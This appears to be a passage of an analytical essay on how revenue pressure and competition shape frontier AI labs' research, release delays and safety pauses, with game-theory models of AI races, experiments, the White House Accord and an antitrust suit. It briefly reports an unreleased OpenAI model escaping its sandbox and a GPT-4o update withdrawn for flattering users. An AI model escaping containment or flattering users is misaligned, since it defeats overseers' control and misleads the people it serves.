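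Cheaper models are a more serious threat to Amodei's argument. He expects large profits once training costs stop growing, but Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, describes labs as locked into releasing ever more expensive models because open models would otherwise catch up and offer the same capabilities for much less. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026, so a lab that stopped training could lose its advantage after only a few months of lower costs. Econjared reports that large companies such as AT&T are already moving more of their work to open models.

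A lab may earn money from distillation, since competitors pay for the answers they train on. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation but hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

There are good replies to this. Followers need chips and researchers too, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. If nobody could afford a larger model, the existing ones would stay up to date for longer, so L would rise and more of them would repay their costs. Epoch AI adds that a few large sellers can make good profits even while competing, because customers have few alternatives. It also notes that labs can specialise or build products that are hard to leave. But these replies concern the industry as a whole, and a particular lab could still go bankrupt while its competitors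 waited for costs to level off.

Econjared accepts that somebody will probably make trillions of dollars from AI eventually, but doubts that it will happen fast enough. Several independent estimates, including its own, put the extra revenue needed to justify the spending on AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, revenue has to almost double every year until 2030. That is well below the recent pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined sales grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. But they would have to keep doubling long after they had become as large as today's biggest technology companies.

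## How the need for revenue changes research and releases

Anthropic owes about $70 billion for compute over the next 12 months, regardless of what its researchers discover. A lab with bills that large needs its next model to sell well, which can affect how its managers divide chips between teams, whom they hire and when they release models. The effect is easiest to see at Google DeepMind, because it did years of research before it had much to sell.

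### DeepMind's turn towards Gemini

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and for years let it work mostly on long-term science. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged the lab with its other main AI group, Google Brain. In October 2024 it moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the second move would improve feedback between the two groups and get new models into the app faster.

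Google organised DeepMind more tightly around improving and selling Gemini as it tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, Nolan reports. For commercial reasons, DeepMind also reviewed papers more strictly, which made it harder to publish studies that might expose weaknesses in Google's products.

The reassignment of most of the AlphaFold2 authors is weaker evidence of this change than it first appears. Some went to Gemini projects, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. AlphaFold2 was also about five years old by then, and any lab would eventually have reassigned its team.

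DeepMind's recent hiring suggests that it cares about more than Gemini. According to Zeki Data, it has gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science while losing ground in computer vision and language models. This is partly because rivals pay most for people who know language models. But Google can evidently still pay for fusion research while it tries to catch up in chatbots.

The former engineer who complained about having to build products was talking about people who joined before 2023. Later recruits knew they were joining the company that makes Gemini, so this resentment should fade as the older staff leave. DeepMind could then end up with few people who want to do open-ended research, even if nobody decides to stop it.

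### How customers shaped Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built Claude into their products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. A lab with such customers has good reason to train its models for the work those companies do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had focused less on math and programming competition problems and more on the tasks businesses use models for. It introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, the same day.

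By early 2026, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). That was more than half of what Anthropic earned in 2025. It is hard to tell how much this revenue changed Anthropic's research, because a model that sells to programmers also writes code for Anthropic's own researchers. The decision to abandon video is a clearer case, since video would have used chips without helping either group.

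Many customers don't need the best model. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business AI use, up from 23% a year earlier, Bloomberg Opinion reported. Microsoft and Meta had also cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own tools. Christian Klein, chief executive of the software company SAP, told Big Technology, "We don't need to always use the best, best model". If enough customers agree, a lab earns more by making a good model cheap, or by building products that customers don't want to give up, than by improving its top model. Claude Code is one such product, and it makes Anthropic less dependent on companies that resell its models inside their own products.

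OpenAI has hundreds of millions of consumers to please, and their reactions can affect training directly. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the new version flattered people. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

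In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. Advertising was among the postponed projects, according to press reports, so OpenAI put off a new source of revenue to avoid losing users. It began testing advertisements about two months later. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, told staff to drop side projects and concentrate on coding and business customers, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI closed Sora, its video project, the same month.

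### Serving customers or training the next model

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because heavy use of its Astra model had left it short of compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI gave up $2 million a month for every 10,000 people it turned away. It had paused frontier training less than a month earlier, so any chips the pause freed for customers weren't enough to meet demand.

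Anthropic's accounts show roughly how much revenue it gives up by keeping chips for research. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 for each dollar of compute that served paying customers. It kept more than twice as much compute for training, research and its own staff, although customers wanted more than it could supply. At the average rate, moving $100 million of that compute to customers would have brought in about $680 million more.

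The real gain would have been smaller, because the extra customers might have paid less and some of the chips might have suited training better. But even at a quarter of the average rate, the sales would have exceeded the cost of the compute. Anthropic evidently expected its research to be worth more than the sales it gave up. So a lab that needs revenue doesn't always take chips away from research, though it probably favours the research most likely to produce a model that sells.

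Revenue also pays for work that isn't sold as a product. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) and plans to move more than 100 others. A lab short of money would find it harder to spare staff for this work.

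### Launches and price cuts in response to rivals

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched its small reasoning model o3-mini four days later. But before R1 appeared, Altman had said that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so DeepSeek can't have brought that launch forward by much.

GPT-5.2 is a stronger case. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman's code-red memo and a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the launch forward to answer Gemini 3. Simo said the model had been in development for months, and that the code red added resources but didn't set the release date. Outsiders can't check this account without seeing the original schedule, and a company has reason not to admit rushing a model.

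Rivals' effect on prices is easier to document. DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price in May 2024, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their prices. Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97%. The price cuts by American labs in 2026 are harder to attribute to competition, because the newer models also cost less to run.

### When labs held back

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were launching models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei delayed the release for more tests, a decision he called "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After nearly a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The case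 shows that Anthropic would wait for a test result under pressure, but not what it would have done if the result had been bad.

Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos for much longer. In April 2026 it previewed the model only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking skills to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, Anthropic spent those months behind OpenAI in the public rankings while holding back a better model.

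Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. The limited release of Mythos may partly belong in the last group, because Anthropic was short of chips that spring and might not have been able to offer the model to everyone anyway.

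Caution can also help a lab compete for researchers. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts people.

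*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said the training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

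### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

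Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei called these "costly delays".

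In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The frontier moves 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 1.6 points in six weeks, which is twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Anthropic could lose first place if the whole delay carried through to the model's release.

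The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that starting an Anthropic training run six weeks late would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the late run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

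A third measure might matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The group's median estimate is that, if this wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but the wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

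Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence for a real delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, the company told investors it had recently postponed a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

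The delays have done Anthropic little visible harm so far. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Pausing releases for a few weeks while those models are new probably won't hurt sales much. A pause lasting into the summer would hurt them more, because most of Anthropic's revenue has come from models less than six months old.

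### Whether a stock market listing adds pressure

A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and its share price can fall quickly when growth slows. A fall matters especially at a lab that pays its researchers partly in shares, because rivals can then hire them more easily. Bloomberg Opinion reported that even before Anthropic listed, one financial commentator reacted to its slower third-quarter growth by writing "It's over". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company that must now meet Wall Street's expectations while keeping its safety values.

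Much of the pressure existed before the listing. In July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter describing "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz published the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had also signed most of its large compute contracts by then or soon afterwards, and it would owe that money whether or not it went public.

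Anthropic's founders are fairly well protected from new shareholders. They hold special Class F shares that should let them run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to keep the company to its public mission, takes over once enough founders have left. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a competent corporate overseer than a body concerned with AI safety.

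This structure lets the founders give up profit for safety, but it doesn't make them do so. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, and he used it to spend heavily on catching up. Anthropic's founders also own a great deal of stock, and their employees want theirs to keep its value. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow its development on its own. Anthropic has since gone somewhat further than his conclusion suggested, although *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still argues that limits on the pace of progress require coordination between companies.

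Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day in November when it announced the training delay, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at the close. The price may also have already reflected the delay, which the prospectus had disclosed five weeks earlier.

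OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so it doesn't have to publish quarterly reports yet, but it still has to please investors. Its sales don't cover its costs, so it depends on private backers more than Anthropic depends on the stock market. OpenAI paused training while it was a private company with large losses, and Anthropic delayed its own run while preparing to list. Two cases are too few to show whether going public makes a lab less cautious.

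Anthropic faces a harder choice in January, when it has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start the delayed run. Its first annual results as a listed company are due soon afterwards, and employees may sell more of their shares once those results are published.

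## How close rivalry affects speed and safety

When Anthropic decides in January whether to start its delayed training run, it will have to guess what OpenAI would do if Anthropic waited longer. Economists have studied such guesses since the 1980s, first in patent races and more recently in races to build AI. Their models differ on whether close rivals have to go as fast as they can.

### Races for a patent

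In a patent race, several firms work on the same invention and only the first to finish gets the prize. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) and *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which firms adjust their effort as they watch each other's progress. A firm that falls behind may try less hard, because it would have to spend a lot just to catch up.

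A small example shows why. Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth $100 million. In each round, both spend on research, and one moves a step closer to the invention. A firm's chance of taking that step equals its share of the round's spending. The table gives each firm's best spending when firm A is one step from the invention.

| Steps firm B still needs | A's spending this round | B's spending this round | Total |
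|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level with A) | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $14.1 million | $4.7 million | $18.8 million |
| 3 | $1.4 million | $0.07 million | $1.5 million |

When the firms are level, the round decides the race, so both spend heavily and each expects a net gain of $25 million. If B is a step behind, A can win the patent in this round but B can only draw level. Winning the round is then worth $75 million to A ($100 million instead of $25 million) and $25 million to B, so both spend less, and B much less. When B is two steps behind, it spends almost nothing, so A can spend less too. By the same reasoning, a researcher's small improvement is worth most to a lab that is tied with a rival.

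The example fits AI labs only partly. Anthropic and OpenAI are close and spend enormous sums, as in the top row. But when Meta was far behind in 2025, it spent more instead of giving up. A patent race ends when one firm wins the only prize, but a lab in fourth place can still sell its models and can overtake the leaders with a new method. A company as rich as Meta can also try to buy several steps at once.

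### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with some capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. If the winner chose a safety level s, between 0 and 1, its AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

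Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore stop its rival from undercutting it only if:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

With complete enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead can take enough precautions for a 60% chance of a safe AI and still win, while one that is 0.1 ahead can manage only 10%. If enmity is half as strong, the leader with the 0.1 lead can reach 20%. A close race is therefore more dangerous than a lopsided one, especially when enmity between the teams is high.

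More teams can also raise the danger in this model. Better information about rivals' capabilities can too, since a team that knows its rival is right behind has a stronger reason to cut safety. But each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down because another has.

### When two rivals can both slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions also improve, at a fixed speed g that is lower than the firms' top speed, and they set a threshold below which AI carries no risk of disaster. Once the more capable firm crosses the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time. The risk doesn't fall as that firm gets further ahead of safety, and it usually grows. A disaster permanently ends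 both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Both α and β are positive, and α is larger, so a firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress raises both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is fear of disaster.

When the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold, they can race past it or pace themselves by advancing at speed g, which keeps the risk at zero. If both pace themselves, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that does so alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's faster progress keeps reducing its profit.

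Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the "effective hazard", the constant risk that would hurt a firm as much as the changing risk it faces when both firms race from the threshold. They look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
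| Between the two costs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

When the hazard is low, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival always races. In between, each firm wants to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or slowing down.

In one example from the middle range, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. The two costs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit, future profits are worth 0.40 to each firm if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would be 16% better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slowed down for a while against a rival that always races would get only 0.340, so it would race too.

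In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up. Its progress raises its profit without adding danger, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. Catching up quickly also gives the leader more reason to wait, since both firms can advance together sooner.

Two firms that are level with each other and have already passed the safety threshold may both pause until safety catches up. Either could gain a lead by continuing, but that would increase a risk that threatens its own profits. If safety is too far behind, both firms race, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and a long pause would mean giving up growth without removing the danger for some time.

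If Anthropic and OpenAI followed this strategy, they would hold back while Google, Meta and the others caught up. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in August look a little like that, but each company said it had its own safety work to do. The model also has only two firms, whereas a leader with several followers can't be sure that all of them will slow down once they catch up.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real labs, because nobody has measured the effective hazard or the value of a lead. Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But even very fast safety research doesn't remove the racing equilibrium when risk grows in proportion to the distance from safety. The calculation counts only the firms' own lost profits, so companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace more readily.

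### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

A firm can follow a rival's example only if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it starts from behind, and the cheating firm earns more until a disaster happens.

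Openness makes a difference only when the hazard is in the middle range, where firms can keep up mutual pacing only if the lag is short enough. When the hazard is low, they can't keep it up even with a short lag, and when it is high, the length of the lag doesn't matter because they can always keep it up.

This is a practical problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because both have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report suggest that a lab may be unwilling to publish much about that progress.

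Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the teams in their model can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, and the expectation of punishment can keep both firms slow. However, an evaluator's report that revealed how to build a better model would help rivals race. Reporting only the model's level of capability would reduce that risk.

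### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower three labs would go under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

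| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

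The common rule is the single research share that would give the labs the highest joint payoff. They would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times what it would be under a common rule.

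The shared hazard accounts for 0.5 points of that figure. A lab that speeds up endangers all three, but it counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. A lab that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%. This advantage comes entirely at the rivals' expense, so it disappears when a common rule shifts all three labs' timing equally.

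The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan first removes the prize for speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule brings. If Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the improvement. No single percentage is correct, because the two effects multiply each other.

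If adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, each additional lab makes the others race harder, because they have one more competitor to take the prize from and each takes a smaller share of the danger into account. If every lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises with each additional lab, up to the five that Gan tested.

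One lab cutting its research alone reduces the risk far less than a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement under the common rule. Most of this gain comes from the restrained lab's own cut, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals hadn't slowed at all.

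### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

The 18-month figure is an assumption, although it appears in the table beside the results. Gan took it and the 75% chance of catastrophe from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69-month figure is a result of the model, but it depends on these inputs and many others, such as how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous.

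The result is sensitive to these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the improvement, averaged over the two orders, down from 65%. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest strength makes labs choose the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

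In Gan's model, labs can't change their research share once the race has begun, so they can't respond to each other as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's model may therefore understate how well a voluntary pledge would work, because a lab that could watch its rivals and speed up again if they cheated would have less to fear from slowing down.

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately, so that they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research then makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. They are level with each other but don't race, which suggests that the danger comes less from closeness than from the chance to get ahead. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this ideal because they arrive late, leave out private research and help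 foreign rivals.

### Experiments with people and language models

The theories assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

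In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

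Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent had chosen it, depending on the statistical model.

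The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and only in an analysis that included each player's first choice. In simpler analyses that didn't account for what the players had just done, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

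The game also differs from the AI race in that only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind had little to fear from taking risks. A catastrophe that hurt every lab would give a follower more reason for caution. The game didn't reward mutual restraint in each round either, since two Unsafe players earned 2 points each and two Safe players earned 1 each.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. They recorded 60 player histories for each model and compared them with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most of the seven models are small and well behind the frontier.

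The effect of falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it led (63%).

It is unclear whether such choices are strategic. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how the race would change after a move only 22% of the time. The experiments with people are therefore better evidence about labs, although a manager deciding on a training run has far more time and information, and far more money at stake, than someone playing an online game.

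### What decides between racing and restraint

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe won't deter labs from racing when the winner takes everything. Suppose a lab expects its rival to deploy an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the lab does. If the lab deploys a similar AI first, it faces the same 20% risk but may win the prize, whereas if it waits, it still faces that risk and wins nothing. Because the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad either way, its size doesn't affect the lab's choice.

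The risk of catastrophe cancels out of a lab's decision only if its rival will go ahead anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a lab that waits reduces the risk because its rival waits too, so the risk no longer cancels out. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. The players in that model choose before the race begins, but Tan thinks that once it is under way, each side will assume the other's speed is fixed.

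Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. That isn't true of the AI business today, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues. It would become more realistic if AI that builds its own successors gave the first lab to develop it a lead that widened by itself. Labs that believe this will happen have a reason to race now, even if second place still pays well.

Close rivalry raises the reward for speed, because a small improvement can decide who is ahead. It can also make mutual restraint possible, because labs that are level have no lead to lose by waiting and can expect to advance together afterwards. Restraint is more likely if labs can see each other's progress and respond to it, if they expect a serious risk of a disaster that would harm them badly, and if second place is worth having.

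In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms with identical beliefs about the risk may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study tended to copy their opponents' risky moves, which is modest evidence that such expectations can be self-reinforcing.

None of these models includes staff who can leave. A lab that slows down might lose researchers who want to work at the frontier, and a rival that hired them would learn what the slower lab had tried. Its restraint would then achieve even less than in Gan's model, because it could help rivals speed up. But recruits also reveal what their old lab has built in private, which shortens the time a lab can race unnoticed and makes cheating less attractive. Some researchers might also prefer a cautious lab, as Dario Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits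 did. Nobody has worked out which of these effects would be largest.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (under its old name, xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It isn't legally enforceable, and other executives who attended, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, didn't sign it (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

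Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the Accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

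The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each lab would gain as much from speed as before and the race wouldn't slow. The Accord could still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would use all their remaining compute for capability research. With the same amount of safety work and a common speed limit, the chance would be 4%.

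Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the Accord could also help if auditors who see unreleased models assured each company that its rivals aren't secretly racing. But under the Accord, auditors report to the board of the company they examine, and Gan notes that nothing requires the results to become public. Rivals may therefore learn little. Publishing a few comparable measures of each lab's best internal model would help more, provided they didn't reveal how to build it.

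The Accord might also have changed what the companies expect of each other, which matters when they could either race or go more slowly. That would have required a promise about speed. Basu sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Amodei, who favours a slower pace, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

### The antitrust dispute

If AI labs agreed with each other to slow down, they might break competition law. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether the agreements also do some good. An agreement to delay better models could look much the same to customers who want them.

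In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon publicly supported the idea. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

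Both sides can use the models to support their case. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, as a cartel would try to do. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and gain from avoiding a catastrophe. A slower pace would free some compute to serve customers, but better AI models would arrive later. Because Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, it can't show whether customers would be better off, and Gan doesn't claim it proves an antitrust exemption harmless.

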